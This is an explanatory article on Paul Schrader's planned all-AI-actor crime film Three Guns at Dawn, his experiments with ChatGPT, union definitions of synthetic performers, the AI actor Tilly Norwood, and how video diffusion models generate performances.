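# Paul Schrader's plan for a film with only AI actors

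## What Schrader said in September 2026 and the film he plans

The American writer and director Paul Schrader plans to make *Three Guns at Dawn*, a crime film in which AI actors would play every part. An AI actor is a computer-generated character that looks like a real person on screen but depicts no identifiable one. Union contracts and laws call it a "synthetic performer". Schrader set out the plan in the first days of September 2026, while he was at the Venice Film Festival to present a different film. When an interviewer asked him what AI would do to jobs, he answered that the jobs had gone and that no amount of protest would stop it. That remark has drawn much more attention than the film. By early December 2026 Schrader had a script, but hardly anything else about the production was public.

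Schrader was born in July 1946 and grew up in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in a Dutch Calvinist family that did not allow moviegoing. Singh (2026), in *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write*, describes him catching a bus downtown and sneaking into the Majestic Theatre to see a Disney comedy. He made his name with the screenplay of *Taxi Driver* (1976), directed by Martin Scorsese and starring Robert De Niro, and later directed films including *American Gigolo* and *Mishima*. His late films began with *First Reformed*, about a troubled minister, which Festival de Cannes' *Oh, Canada, Paul Schrader's puzzle film* dates to 2017. He followed it with *The Card Counter*, *Master Gardener* and then *Oh, Canada*, with Richard Gere.

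The film he brought to Venice, *The Basics of Philosophy*, follows the same pattern. A philosophy professor hides something he did years ago and cannot decide whether he deserves forgiveness. It is an ordinary production with a human cast and crew. La Biennale di Venezia's page for the film lists eight principal actors, headed by Jack Huston and Sofia Boutella, along with a cinematographer, a production designer, a costume designer and a make-up artist. The film runs 94 minutes and played out of competition.

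Schrader spoke to reporters in Venice on September 4. The Reuters report *Schrader returns to guilt and redemption in Venice premiere* (Balmer, 2026) doesn't mention AI, but it does cover his comments on money. He has made four films since 2021, which he credited largely to digital technology. A shoot that used to take more than 40 days, he said, now takes less than half that and costs far less. He also chooses locations by their tax breaks, which is why *The Basics of Philosophy* takes place in the Midwest. An AI cast would be a much larger step than a cheaper camera, but Schrader has spent years looking for ways to make films with less.

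### The interviews

The remarks that caused the stir came from an interview with The Hollywood Reporter, an American trade paper, in the week of the premiere. The A.V. Club relayed them on September 4 in *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*. Schrader had described a noir about three brothers, a corrupt cop, a drug dealer and a serial killer, "built around AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors." The A.V. Club inferred from the context that he meant *Three Guns at Dawn*, a project he had talked about since 2023. The film site The Playlist drew the same conclusion that day in *'Three Guns At Dawn' Will Be Made Entirely With AI* (2026).

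Asked about AI's impact on jobs, Schrader said, "Those jobs are gone, babe," and added, "You can scream 'Stop AI' all you want, but you can't stop it." Several outlets printed these remarks within a week, but they all come from one conversation. It is unclear from the reports which jobs he meant. The question was general, and the plan he had just described would do away with actors and perhaps the costume designer and make-up artist too, so he could have meant any of these jobs or the whole industry.

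The A.V. Club jokingly attributed Schrader's fatalism to his "life-long Calvinist determinism". Schrader had partly supplied the joke himself when he told the reporters in Venice that his childhood had been one of predestination.

Two days later The Playlist published its own interview with him from the festival, *Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI* (2026), in which he said that Black actors had turned the script down and that AI had relieved him of the need for them. That remark drew more anger than the one about jobs. He also sounded less certain about timing. The A.V. Club's hostile piece, *Paul Schrader just going to let AI do his racist movie*, quotes him as saying that some people think the change is coming and some think it is already here, that people are upset, and that he can understand why. "Musicians are getting hit first," he went on. "Then actors." This seems to conflict with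 what he had told The Hollywood Reporter, because if musicians come first and actors next, at least some acting jobs have yet to go. In one week Schrader described the same losses as finished and as under way, so a fair test of his claim has to allow for both versions.

By September 10 he was also qualifying the plan. Giacomazzo (2026), in *Paul Schrader Says AI Means He 'Didn't Need Black Actors'*, reported that Schrader regarded the AI film as a technological experiment and did not intend to give up conventional filmmaking. He said he was "fascinated by the technological possibilities" and that the story was not the main attraction. He had three films without AI lined up and expected to start the first in October. Around the same time, he revised his account of the casting trouble in a message to the magazine MovieMaker, blaming a shortage of bankable actors, whose names are enough to persuade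 financiers to fund a film.

Schrader does not explain the phrase "human prototypes" in the published quotations. He most likely means a cast of invented people, generated only from a description. Artificial characters can also be created through hybrid performances, in which a human supplies the movement, face or voice and software changes or completes it. Schrader seems to have ruled that out, at least as an ideal. According to Geo News (2026), he told an industry event in May that the real breakthrough would be "an AI protagonist, not a hybrid." But he has not said whose voices the three brothers will have. If human actors record the dialogue, *Three Guns at Dawn* will be a hybrid, and some performers will have been paid for it.

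The reports are also unclear about how much of the film software would make. In an all-AI-actor film, no human performer appears on screen, but a crew might still build sets, light them and shoot backgrounds. In a fully AI-generated film, the streets, rooms, camera moves and sound are synthetic too. The Playlist's September 4 headline describes the film as "made entirely with AI", and The A.V. Club, citing The Playlist's interview, took this to mean that the whole film would be generated. Schrader's quoted words establish only that the cast would be AI. The difference matters to the argument about jobs because only a fully generated film would do without most of a crew.

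### How the script got here

Schrader wrote *Three Guns at Dawn* during the Hollywood strikes of 2023. That summer he said he wanted Antoine Fuqua, the director of *Training Day*, to direct it. By December, Fuqua had become the producer, had sold the script to Netflix and wanted Schrader to direct, according to World of Reel, which cited an interview Schrader gave to the French newspaper Le Monde. The story is set in South Central Los Angeles, and its three brothers are Black. Schrader worried that he would be accused of cultural appropriation. Fuqua had told him there was no cause for it, but Schrader remained torn and suggested co-directing with a Black filmmaker. The Playlist's *'Three Guns At Dawn'* covered the same doubts while Schrader was shooting *Oh, Canada*, and described the Netflix film as already lined up.

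The planned film may have grown out of a story about Schrader and his brother. Around the release of *Oh, Canada*, Schrader told the magazine A Rabbit's Foot that he keeps writing stories about the two of them that turn into something else, and that one had become a story about three Black youths in Los Angeles. He gave no title, but he probably meant this film.

The project then stalled, and Schrader has given more than one account of how. In the version from his Hollywood Reporter interview, Fuqua left and the film was later "reconfigured" as an AI project. Schrader told The Playlist that the script went out to actors, found no takers and "sort of died" until AI came along. In the MovieMaker version, he and Fuqua first failed to sign three bankable Black actors, then Schrader rewrote the brothers as white men and failed again. These accounts could all be true of the same three years, but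 they all come from Schrader, and none includes a date or reason for Fuqua's departure.

It is unclear who the characters are after the rewrite. Gizmodo's *Paul Schrader Would Rather Use AI Than Just Not Be Racist* quotes him as saying that he had "originally" written the film about three Black brothers. When he told The Playlist that he no longer needed Black actors, he added "We're making them!", which suggests that the brothers are Black again, though he has not said so directly.

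Accounts of the third brother differ too. World of Reel reported in 2023 that he was a serial killer, and Schrader described him the same way to The Hollywood Reporter. In the Playlist interview, published that same week, Schrader called him "a sexual criminal", and Giacomazzo describes him as a serial sex offender. He may be both, or perhaps the character changed between drafts and Schrader was talking from memory. The other two brothers have not changed. One is a corrupt policeman and the other works in the drug trade. The three brothers spend the film trying to kill one another.

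### What exists and what does not

The script exists in at least one version and probably in several. Schrader has repeatedly announced his decision to make it with AI actors and has defended that decision under criticism. The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader claims to have the "perfect script" for an AI-generated feature* reported that he had already told Vanity Fair in an earlier interview that he had a script that would suit an all-AI film, though he did not name it.

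No budget, financier or distributor for *Three Guns at Dawn* was reported in the coverage from September to late November. Netflix bought the script in 2023, but it is unreported whether the company still owns it, has sold it back or has any interest in the AI version. This could matter because a writer who has sold a screenplay cannot normally take it elsewhere without the buyer's agreement.

Schrader has not named the software either. The A.V. Club mentions ChatGPT in connection with his plans, but as part of a joke about his habits. A film of this kind needs a generative video model, an AI system that produces moving images from text, pictures or other video, and several companies sell one. He also has not said whether he would work with a specialist studio or with a few technicians of his own. His "we" in "We're making them!" implies collaborators, and it might also imply that somebody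 had started designing the characters by September, but a pronoun is weak evidence. No producer has publicly taken Fuqua's place.

The film has no start date or release date. LiFO's *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026), a Greek report from November 21 whose title means "Paul Schrader is preparing a new film with AI", describes him as still preparing. That week's coverage was mostly about a separate experiment in which he had an AI draft a screenplay in his style, so it is weak evidence about the state of *Three Guns at Dawn*.

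All this is normal for an independent film at an early stage. Directors announce projects to attract money, usually at festivals. But no AI-acted shot from *Three Guns at Dawn* has been released, so nobody can yet cite the film as proof of anything.

### The films ahead of it in the queue

Schrader presented *Three Guns at Dawn* as the last of three films he wanted to make next. The first, *Non Compos Mentis*, is a noir with a human cast about sexual obsession, in which two brothers love the same woman. According to The A.V. Club, the second, *The Doors of Perception*, will include about 15 minutes of AI-generated images meant to convey the effect of ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew. Generated images are easier to use for hallucinations than for a crime story like *Three Guns at Dawn*, whose three brothers have to look the same for a whole feature. A hallucination can melt and change shape,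 and a face that changes from one shot to the next may even help.

The reports differ on the number of films. The A.V. Club lists three, two of which use AI. Balmer also counts three. Giacomazzo counts three films without AI plus the AI film, for a total of four. Schrader may count *The Doors of Perception* as a non-AI film, which would be reasonable if people play the parts and software supplies only the visions. Even then, one of Giacomazzo's three non-AI films has no title.

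If the shoot planned for October was *Non Compos Mentis*, as its place at the top of the list suggests, its history is a reason for caution about Schrader's dates. At Cannes in May 2024, he said he would shoot it that autumn and told the press conference that his producer already had most of the money, as Screen Daily (2024) reported. In August, *Paul Schrader to Continue 'Man in A Room' Trilogy* (Ruimy, 2024) reported that the shoot was planned for November. Instead, Schrader rewrote the script and made *The Basics of Philosophy* first, finishing that shoot in July 2025. In October 2025, World of Reel's *Paul Schrader Says He's Shooting Two Movies in 2026* (2025) listed *Non Compos Mentis* as likely to be one of the two. *Paul Schrader's 'Non Compos Mentis' to Star Liam Hemsworth, Caleb Landry Jones* (Ruimy, 2026) reported the cast the following February, and also named Dianne Wiest. When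 Giacomazzo reported the planned October start, it was still a month away and about two years later than the first date Schrader had given.

Schrader had a finished script, a known cast and, by his own account, most of the money for a film that was still delayed by about two years. *Three Guns at Dawn* has two films ahead of it, and no funding for it has been announced. An AI film may be easier to schedule, since it has no actors' calendars to match and no locations to book, and Schrader could presumably work on it between shoots. But he could also run out of time. He is 80 and has had serious health problems, and he directed *Master Gardener* while carrying an oxygen tank. He told an interviewer in 2025 that at his age "you're one phone call away", and that he hoped to make a couple more films.

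### What he is claiming

The September remarks run together several claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

- AI actors can carry a feature film. Schrader never put it in so many words in September, but the plan makes no sense without it. In May he had set the bar higher and said that such a film should also make money. Calling *Three Guns at Dawn* an experiment concedes that the answer is still open.
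- AI actors solve a casting problem. He says he could not get the film made with people because he could not find three willing actors with bankable names, and that an AI actor does not need to be bankable. This is mainly a claim about financiers. It can fail even if the characters look perfect, should nobody want to fund a film with no stars in it.
- The jobs are already gone. This is a statement about the present, so employment figures bear on it in a way they cannot bear on a forecast. His other version, musicians first and then actors, is weaker and easier to defend.
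- Nobody can stop it. Unions, legislators, courts and audiences all have some means of trying, and "it" might be the technology itself, its use in films or the loss of work that follows.

Each of these claims could be true without the others, though people who reject one tend to reject them all, and Schrader's phrasing encourages that. Film work could shrink badly even if no AI actor ever holds an audience for 90 minutes, for instance if software replaced only background actors, who fill out scenes without speaking. *Three Guns at Dawn* could also get made, turn out well and put very few people out of work, because the version with human actors was never going to be made.

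## Tool or author: Schrader's own experiments with AI

An author makes choices, and a tool carries them out. A typewriter is a tool, but software that returns a whole plot from a one-sentence prompt is harder to classify, because the person typing has chosen very little of the plot. Schrader has described AI both ways. In January 2025 he wrote that it was smarter than he was, and in October he called it "just a tool". If AI actors are tools, the performances in *Three Guns at Dawn* will be Schrader's own work. If they aren't, much of the acting will consist of choices that neither he nor any actor made.

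### Film ideas in seconds

In an early experiment in May 2023, Schrader typed "bald", "sick" and "Richard Gere" into his phone to show an interviewer what would happen, according to RealClearBooks' *A Conversation With Paul Schrader* (2023). The software produced a sickly, bald Gere, and they both laughed. Gere went on to play a dying man in *Oh, Canada*, so Schrader may have been trying out a look for the part. Schrader was using AI as a tool here, since he knew roughly what he wanted to see and the software drew it.

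Schrader went much further in his Facebook posts of January 2025. On January 16, according to Stanton (2025), he wrote that AI had better ideas than he did and more efficient ways to execute them. He compared the moment to 1997, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov realised that the computer Deep Blue was going to beat him. He had also given ChatGPT an old script and asked for improvements. The Independent's *Taxi Driver writer Paul Schrader asked ChatGPT for film ideas* quotes him saying that the notes, which took five seconds, were "as good or better than I've ever received" from a film executive.

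That may be an easy standard to meet. David Goyer, former showrunner of the television series *Foundation*, says in *The Elephant in the Room* (Dotan, 2025) that he suspects a chatbot writes most of the notes he now gets from networks. Notes also leave the writer in charge, because the script already exists and the writer can ignore them.

On January 17, Schrader asked ChatGPT for "an idea for Paul Schrader film" and then made the same request for twelve other directors, among them Ingmar Bergman and Quentin Tarantino. *Paul Schrader Has the “Perfect Script” to Make His Next Film* (Ruimy, 2025) reprints his post about the results. Schrader called every idea good, original and fleshed out, and asked why writers should spend months searching for one. He didn't include any of the ideas, so readers couldn't judge them for themselves. JoBlo's *Paul Schrader supports writers using AI to get ideas*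 asked why a writer of his talent would need a machine to tell him what one of his own films might sound like.

### "Just a tool"

By October, Schrader was arguing for the opposite view. When Vanity Fair brought up AI actors, he compared filmmakers who use AI to novelists, in remarks The A.V. Club quotes. He said an author conveys a character's reaction in words, which he called a code, while an actor uses a different code. A filmmaker working with AI becomes "a pixelator", who creates the face and its emotion and can "sculpt it the same way an author sculpts the reaction" in a novel.

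This is a serious argument that makes the filmmaker the author, but it depends on control. A novelist chooses every word of a description, whereas someone who asks a generative video model for a frightened man gets a jaw, a blink and a tilt of the head they didn't specify. Sculpting requires being able to change the blink without changing the jaw. In late 2025 an executive at a large independent studio told Dotan that AI still could not give directors the control and continuity they demand. That was a year ago, and the technology changes quickly. Schrader has since described an AI-assisted project in which he could alter scenes, shots and even the actors' appearance almost instantly. "You didn't have to call the actors back," he said. That is much closer to sculpting, though his remark implies that the project started with human actors.

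Goyer has used AI in a way that fits Schrader's description better. He had written a three-minute scene for *Foundation* that needed to run two minutes, and he had an AI system trim it. It produced five versions that were "not perfect, but close", and an hour's work took five minutes. Although Goyer wrote the scene and set the length, the software picked the lines to cut and he only approved the result, so some of the authorship still shifted to the software.

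Schrader also told Vanity Fair that AI is now better than average at coverage, the reports in which a studio's readers summarise a script and say whether it is any good. Coverage involves judging a writer's choices, so "just a tool" is an odd description of an AI that does it.

The A.V. Club pointed out that even Schrader's hypothetical AI feature would have a man at the computer writing the script. That still appears to be true of *Three Guns at Dawn*, which Schrader wrote in 2023. No report has connected the script with his ChatGPT experiments.

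### The keynote at AI on the Lot

Schrader made his fullest statement on May 28, 2026, in a keynote at AI on the Lot, an annual conference in Los Angeles for filmmakers and technology companies. The organisers counted 2,460 attendees, almost twice as many as the year before, according to Screen Daily's *AI On The Lot*. Amazon MGM Studios supported the event, and Schrader spoke on a soundstage on its lot.

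When Schrader announced on Facebook that he would give a keynote at an AI conference, some writers and artists attacked him for it. "It was as if I shot the family dog," he told the audience, according to *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*.

Most of the speech was about one experiment. Schrader had asked ChatGPT, which he calls "Alex Indigo", for a screenplay idea in his own style. Within seconds it produced a treatment, a prose summary of a film's story, called *The Collection Agency*. Particle.news' *Paul Schrader Says Fully AI Protagonists Could Become Box‑Office Stars* gives the title as *The Collection Agent*. The hero is a lonely debt collector who once campaigned against pornography. He becomes obsessed with a younger woman who performs on a webcam, and his morals collapse. Schrader read parts of the treatment aloud.

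Schrader said he knew people would say "This is second-rate Schrader" if he sent it out. He agreed, but added that it would be first-rate Schrader "soon enough" and was already first-rate *NCIS*, the long-running American police series. StreamingMeme's *Paul Schrader says ChatGPT drafted a film idea in his style* (2026) reports a milder verdict from the same event, "not bad".

Schrader expressed both views of AI in this speech. He placed it in a long line of technologies that artists have used, from the printing press to the synthesizer and digital cameras, and said that artists have plenty of old wine and are only looking for new bottles. But he also said that AI was different, and that artists were "barely keeping a step ahead of the monster".

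The other speakers in Screen Daily's account were closer to seeing AI as a tool. Nik Kleverov, who is directing a film that mixes AI with animation, said that humans still had to be in the loop. The former Nickelodeon executive Albie Hecht advised people to use AI as a tool "before it uses you as a tool". Schrader, the keynote speaker, predicted AI stars and asked why studios still pay extras. Particle.news reported that some of his peers reacted very negatively. It contrasted his position with that of Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM, the conference's host, who prefers hybrid films that keep a large human component.

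Some of the later criticism was about age. StreamingMeme summarised an IndieWire commentary that contrasted established filmmakers who are taking up AI, like Schrader, with younger directors such as Kane Parsons. Schrader had more or less invited this by telling the audience that he didn't have much to fear, because he could "ride into that cinematic sunset on the broken horse called movies", and that younger filmmakers would have to find another way.

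### Does AI only combine?

In the same speech, Schrader explained why he thinks human artists still matter. "AI does not create — it combines," he said, arguing that it can only take ideas from where they already exist. He raised the objection that artists also only combine, and granted that it was valid "to a degree", but replied, "you still have to come up with something."

Schrader's own career supports the objection. He told The Ringer (2024) that he got his flat narration, full of trivial detail, from the French director Robert Bresson. He had also used the joke about the horse before. In 2006, according to BFI's *The Gospel of Paul Schrader*, he said he was content to "ride the broken-down horse called movies into the cinematic sunset".

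The director Steven Soderbergh takes the objection further. In ArtReview's *The Interview* he says he can't see much difference between what AI models do and what he does. He doubts that his first film, *sex, lies, and videotape*, would exist without Mike Nichols's *Carnal Knowledge*. He thinks people who borrow should credit their sources. Chatbots that write treatments don't usually list the films they drew on, and neither do many screenwriters.

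The argument concludes that an AI's idea is nothing new because every part of it comes from somewhere else. The parts may well all come from elsewhere, and the same may be true of Schrader's ideas, but old parts can make a new whole. Schrader himself had called ChatGPT's ideas "original" in January 2025.

*The Collection Agency* fits the first claim well. Schrader supplied one request with his name in it and, without meaning to, his life's work. He told the audience that ChatGPT had read everything he'd ever written in about a minute, but it had probably processed that writing long before his request. Such models are trained on an enormous collection of text before anyone uses them, and that text almost certainly included a lot about his films. ChatGPT then supplied the title, the hero's job and past, the woman and the collapse.

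The model made nearly all the choices in the treatment, which is more than a tool does, but most of them look like choices Schrader made decades ago. *Taxi Driver* also follows a lonely man whose job takes him into other people's lives. In *Hardcore* (1979), which Schrader wrote and directed, a Calvinist father searches the pornography business for his daughter. The debt collecting may be new, though it is the sort of job Schrader would give a character.

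The request made it likely that the AI would borrow from Schrader's old films, as a human writer asked to imitate him would. To learn whether AI can do more than combine existing material, Schrader would have to ask for a good film without naming a filmmaker.

### Ten ideas and a parked BMW

In an interview that The Guardian published on November 21, 2026, Schrader described a longer experiment, which Singh recounts. Schrader asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. By his count half of them were good, and three matched what he could have thought of on his own. After he chose one, the AI divided it into three acts and more than 40 scenes, and he asked to see the opening.

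In LiFO's summary of the AI's output, the moon comes out from behind the clouds over a street at night and lights a BMW parked in front of a two-storey house. "I got scared," Schrader said. "I walked away from the table."

Singh thinks Schrader was scared because he recognised the economy of the writing, which gave a director and cinematographer enough to picture the shot and then stopped about where he would have stopped. Until then he had only been using his taste, as a writer does when someone pitches a story that still has to be written. With the BMW, the AI had started on the writing itself. Schrader judges people's pitches by taste too. Consequence's *Paul Schrader Tried Courting an AI Girlfriend* reports that after he posted about an AI girlfriend who had broken off their conversation, a Facebook commenter proposed a *Taxi Driver* sequel in which Travis Bickle keeps scaring away an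 AI girlfriend, and Schrader answered "I like it".

Two years earlier, the actor and director Ben Affleck had said that AI would struggle to learn this skill. "Art is knowing when to stop," he said in remarks reported by Fortune (2024), and that is a matter of taste. The BMW scene is slight evidence against his claim. But Schrader's scripts contain many examples of where he stops, so the AI may still have been imitating him, only more skillfully.

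The experiment is weak evidence that AI has caught up with Schrader. He was the only judge, and he was picking the best three of ten ideas. He had said in May that he takes four to six months to develop an idea because many fail when he tests them, and he gave no sign that he had tested these three for that long. He seems to have moved from "second-rate" to "as good as mine" in six months, as he had predicted, but he was judging a full treatment the first time and a list of ideas the second.

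LiFO's headline also quotes him as saying of the new AI film, "I am opening a monster's cage." The quote is translated back from Greek, so his English wording may have been different, but the image matches the "monster" of his May speech. It fits badly with calling AI "just a tool". It also fits badly with his claim that nobody can stop AI, because it implies that he could have left the cage shut.

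### Who makes a generated performance

Directors have never been the sole authors of the acting in their films. When a script has a man look at his brother, the actor decides how long the look lasts and what his expression is. Schrader allows for this when he says that actors have their own code. Without the actor, those decisions still have to be made. Schrader could make them himself by describing each look and asking for changes until he gets what he wants, generate many versions and pick one, or take the first result.

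If Schrader controls every movement of his AI actors, he will be more fully the author of the acting than any director of human beings. The A.V. Club complained in September that he wants puppets to say his words, and a puppeteer does have that control. If he instead picks from many versions of a performance, his authorship will be weaker but familiar, because directors already choose between takes.

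If Schrader took whatever the model produced first, he would leave the choices to the model. By his own argument about combining, his cast would then be recycling performances that other people have already given, and if the film needs "something" more, it would have to come from him. Soderbergh told ArtReview that the tools still need a lot of human supervision, which suggests that Schrader couldn't work like this for long.

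Hollywood has tended to judge the use of AI by whether humans control it. The writers' 2023 contract reserves writing credit for humans. In August 2026 Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, presented a framework favouring "human-controlled AI" from a group of actors, executives and technologists convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy. But a director who rejects forty versions of a glance has far more control than one who types a line and accepts the result, and Schrader hasn't said which kind of director he means to be.

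A director can also lose these choices with a human cast. Goyer told Dotan about a friend directing a show in Atlanta who had fallen a few days behind. A studio executive handed the friend an AI-generated list of the minimum shots needed to cover the scene.

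## What an AI actor is and how one is made

Under Hollywood's main acting contract, a generated character does not count as a "synthetic performer" if a human supplies the voice, even if software made every frame of the face. The contract is between SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. They added the term in 2023, after that year's actors' strike, and renegotiated the contract in 2026.

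The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a guide for actors' agents, gives the definition in one sentence with five conditions.

- Generative AI made the character. Characters that animators build and move by hand fall outside the definition.
- The producer has hired no human performer for the role.
- The character is meant to give the clear impression of being a human performer, and does. A cartoon fox fails here, and so does a botched human face that fools nobody.
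- Viewers cannot recognise the character as a particular real performer.
- No human supplies the voice.

A "clear impression" is harder to define when the audience knows the actors are artificial. Schrader has said publicly that his cast will be, so few people will take the three brothers for real men. The condition most likely concerns how a character looks, since otherwise a producer could avoid it by disclosing the use of AI in the credits.

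The 2026 deal seems to have kept all five conditions unchanged. The agents' guide presents them as part of the contract already in force and mentions only a change of name, from "Synthetic Performer" to "Synthetic". The new terms mostly concern when a producer may use a synthetic and what the union can do about it. The guide summarises the deal as it stood before union members voted, so the contract's wording may differ. Members later approved the deal with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

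The ordinary term "AI actor" covers more than the contract's term, "synthetic performer," because it depends only on the character on screen. The contract adds conditions about voices and hiring because a union needs to know whether somebody got a job. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, excludes characters with a live performer's voice from the category. If Schrader hired three voice actors for *Three Guns at Dawn*, the brothers would look the same, but none of them would be a synthetic performer under the contract.

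### Replicas, younger faces, motion capture and cartoons

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of the face, body or voice of an identifiable real person. It differs from an AI actor in whom it depicts, but the technology is nearly the same. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". Producers can now build a replica without scanning the actor, by using the footage they shot for the film, and the 2026 deal makes clear that such a copy still counts as a replica.

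A de-aged actor plays the scene in person, and software then makes the face look younger, as Martin Scorsese's effects team did with Robert De Niro in *The Irishman* (2019). The production hired De Niro, he speaks his own lines and viewers can see that it is him, so he fails at least three of the five conditions.

In a motion-capture role, a performer's movements and expressions drive a digital character, as in *Avatar*. The role is still the performer's, even if the character looks nothing like them. Casting Networks' *What You Need to Know About the New SAG-AFTRA Agreement* quotes the 2023 contract's description of someone employed to provide "facial emotional expressions and body movements" under a director. The union had long treated this as acting, but the studios did not accept it as covered work until 2023.

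An animated character usually has a human voice and does not look like a photographed person.

| | Looks like a real human | Depicts an identifiable person | A human plays the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actor | Yes | No | No, or only in part |
| Digital replica | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| De-aged actor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motion-capture role | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes |
| Animated character | No | Usually not | Usually the voice only |

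### Tilly Norwood

The best-known AI actor is Tilly Norwood, a young brunette whom the British production company Particle6 created in 2025. Its chief executive, Eline van der Velden, a former actor with a master's degree in physics, also runs Xicoia, the company's AI talent studio. Hume (2025), in *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, traces Tilly's first appearance to *AI Commissioner*, a short AI-generated film from July 2025 with a script by ChatGPT. Few people in Hollywood noticed until van der Velden presented Tilly at the Zurich Film Festival that September and said talent agents were interested.

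The union replied within days. Semafor's *Actors’ union rails against AI performer* (2025) quotes its statement that Tilly was "not an actor, it's a character generated by a computer program". The union said the program had been trained on the work of countless performers who had neither agreed nor been paid. It also opposed replacing human performers with synthetics, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. At the time, the union's own contract still used the word "performers" for such characters. The shorter name in the 2026 deal drops that word.

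Tilly has few credits so far. In March 2026 she appeared in a four-minute music video, *Take the Lead*. The character's official website, Particle6's *Tilly Norwood*, also lists a 2026 film called *Audition Tape* and a short in development, *Architectrix*. Her first feature, *Misaligned*, went into development in July, according to *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’* (Stein, 2026). The website now describes her as an "awareness project" about AI and sells an anti-Tilly mug for £22.50. This is very different from van der Velden's original ambition, which Broadcast International reported under the headline *Particle 6 wants AI creation Tilly Norwood ‘to be the next Scarlett...’*.

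In *AI Commissioner*, Tilly probably met all five conditions. Van der Velden created the performance by typing instructions, and Veo 3, Google's video generator, produced the character and her voice. In *Take the Lead*, however, van der Velden acted out the part herself, and software put Tilly's appearance over her movements. Particle6's *AI Superstar Tilly Norwood Drops Debut Musical Comedy Video* (2026) calls her the "real-life actor behind the AI actor", and the company's own account of the video credits an actor. The voice was still artificial, because the song came from Suno, a music generator.

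Tilly was probably a synthetic performer in July 2025 but probably not in March 2026, although her name and face had not changed. The contract's definition applies to a performance in a particular role, so a character can meet it in one film and not in the next. Someone could object that van der Velden owns the company and nobody "hired" her. I doubt that would matter much to an audience, but it might to an arbitrator.

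"I see it more as animation – it's a new medium," Van der Velden says in FEED Magazine's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*. This is a fair description of the work, since animators also make a performance without photographing one, but it doesn't fit the result as well. Tilly looks like a woman in front of a camera, an effect Particle6 worked hard to achieve.

In *Misaligned*, Tilly will play an AI being who has no body and no childhood. The limits in the 2026 deal concern synthetics in human roles, and Crabtree-Ireland said a producer might have a reason to use one for a character who is "itself synthetic". Schrader's policeman, drug dealer and killer, however, are all human roles.

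### Three more hard cases

Val Kilmer died in 2025, and an AI version of him has a leading part in *As Deep as the Grave*, an independent historical drama. The director, Coerte Voorhees, had cast Kilmer while he was alive, but illness and COVID delays kept him from reaching the set. His children approved the AI version and the production paid his estate, according to Lang's *Val Kilmer Resurrected by AI* (2026). If an actor did not consent before death, the union's guidance, quoted in The Journal, requires consent from an authorised representative or the union.

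Kilmer is a digital replica because anyone who has seen *Heat* can recognize him, though press reports often group him with Tilly Norwood. He would still be a replica if his family had not approved, but the producer would have broken the rules. He often looks as he did in the 1990s, but he isn't a de-aged actor because he never performed these scenes.

A generated face that follows a hired performer's movements belongs with motion capture. It looks like an AI actor on screen, but a human has the role, so it is a hybrid performance and does not meet the contract's definition. The case is harder to classify if a producer hires one person for an afternoon to walk and sit down, then uses those movements for all three brothers while software generates every expression. The 2023 description of a capture performer mentions the face and the body, but this person supplied only the body, and it would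 be hard to say that they had played even one of the brothers.

A generated face may happen to look like a star. If viewers recognise the star, the character is no longer a synthetic. But the union's bulletin defines a replica as a character that someone creates "to resemble an actual performer", and here nobody intended the resemblance. The bulletin separately requires consent when producers put an actor's name and a facial feature into a prompt and get recognisable eyes, ears, nose or mouth, but this rule doesn't apply if the producer typed no name. An accidental double therefore seems to fall between the categories, and a deliberate one could too if the producer carefully described the star's features without using the name.

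Most resemblances are weaker than this. Michigan Public (2025) said Tilly had "the Margot Robbie smile", which is far from mistaking her for Robbie. Van der Velden says she wanted an original character and tried to avoid anyone's likeness.

### From a description to a performance

The products that film-makers use to make AI actors change every few months, but the work still generally starts with a face. Priestley, in *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, reports that van der Velden needed almost 2,000 iterations with publicly available tools before she thought "yes, that's her!" Many of these were probably small corrections to an earlier picture rather than new faces. Her company then spent months on Tilly's backstory, name and look.

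Schrader would have to do this three times, and his characters are brothers. They have to look related without looking alike, but image generators often mix the features of two people in the same picture.

The next step is to make reference images, a set of stills that establish the character's look from several angles, with different expressions and in the right clothes. For *AI Commissioner*, Particle6 made its stills with Google's Imagen 4 and produced variations with Runway and Flux. The director then gives the video model one or more of these pictures and a written description of the shot. Van der Velden points out that anyone could upload an image of Tilly to Veo 3 as a reference, although the image is copyrighted.

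The video model turns these instructions into moving pictures by removing noise. In training, a program takes a real clip and mixes it with random static. One common recipe is:

mixed clip = (1 − t) × real clip + t × noise

The number t runs from 0, for a clean clip, to 1, for pure noise. At 0.3, each value in the mixture is 70% picture and 30% noise. The model receives the mixture, t and a description of the clip, and estimates the difference between the noise and the picture. The program measures the error, adjusts the model slightly and repeats this with a huge number of clips.

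To generate a new shot, the program starts at t = 1, with static that has no clip underneath. In each round, the model makes its estimate, guided by the director's description and reference images, and the program removes a little of the noise. After a few dozen rounds, the static has become a shot of a man sitting at a table. The model usually works on a compressed version of the video, and a second network turns the result into full-size frames.

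This is why the same description can produce different takes. If the director runs it again with different static, the man at the table will turn his head differently or pause somewhere else. Van der Velden told Priestley that with this method "you might get lucky and get a good performance".

Character consistency means keeping the same face, body, voice and clothes from shot to shot. It is hard because each shot starts from new random noise. Most video models remove the noise from all the frames of a clip together, so a face usually holds steady within a shot. But only the reference images and the description connect one shot to the next, and they leave many details unspecified, such as how deep the lines are around a man's eyes.

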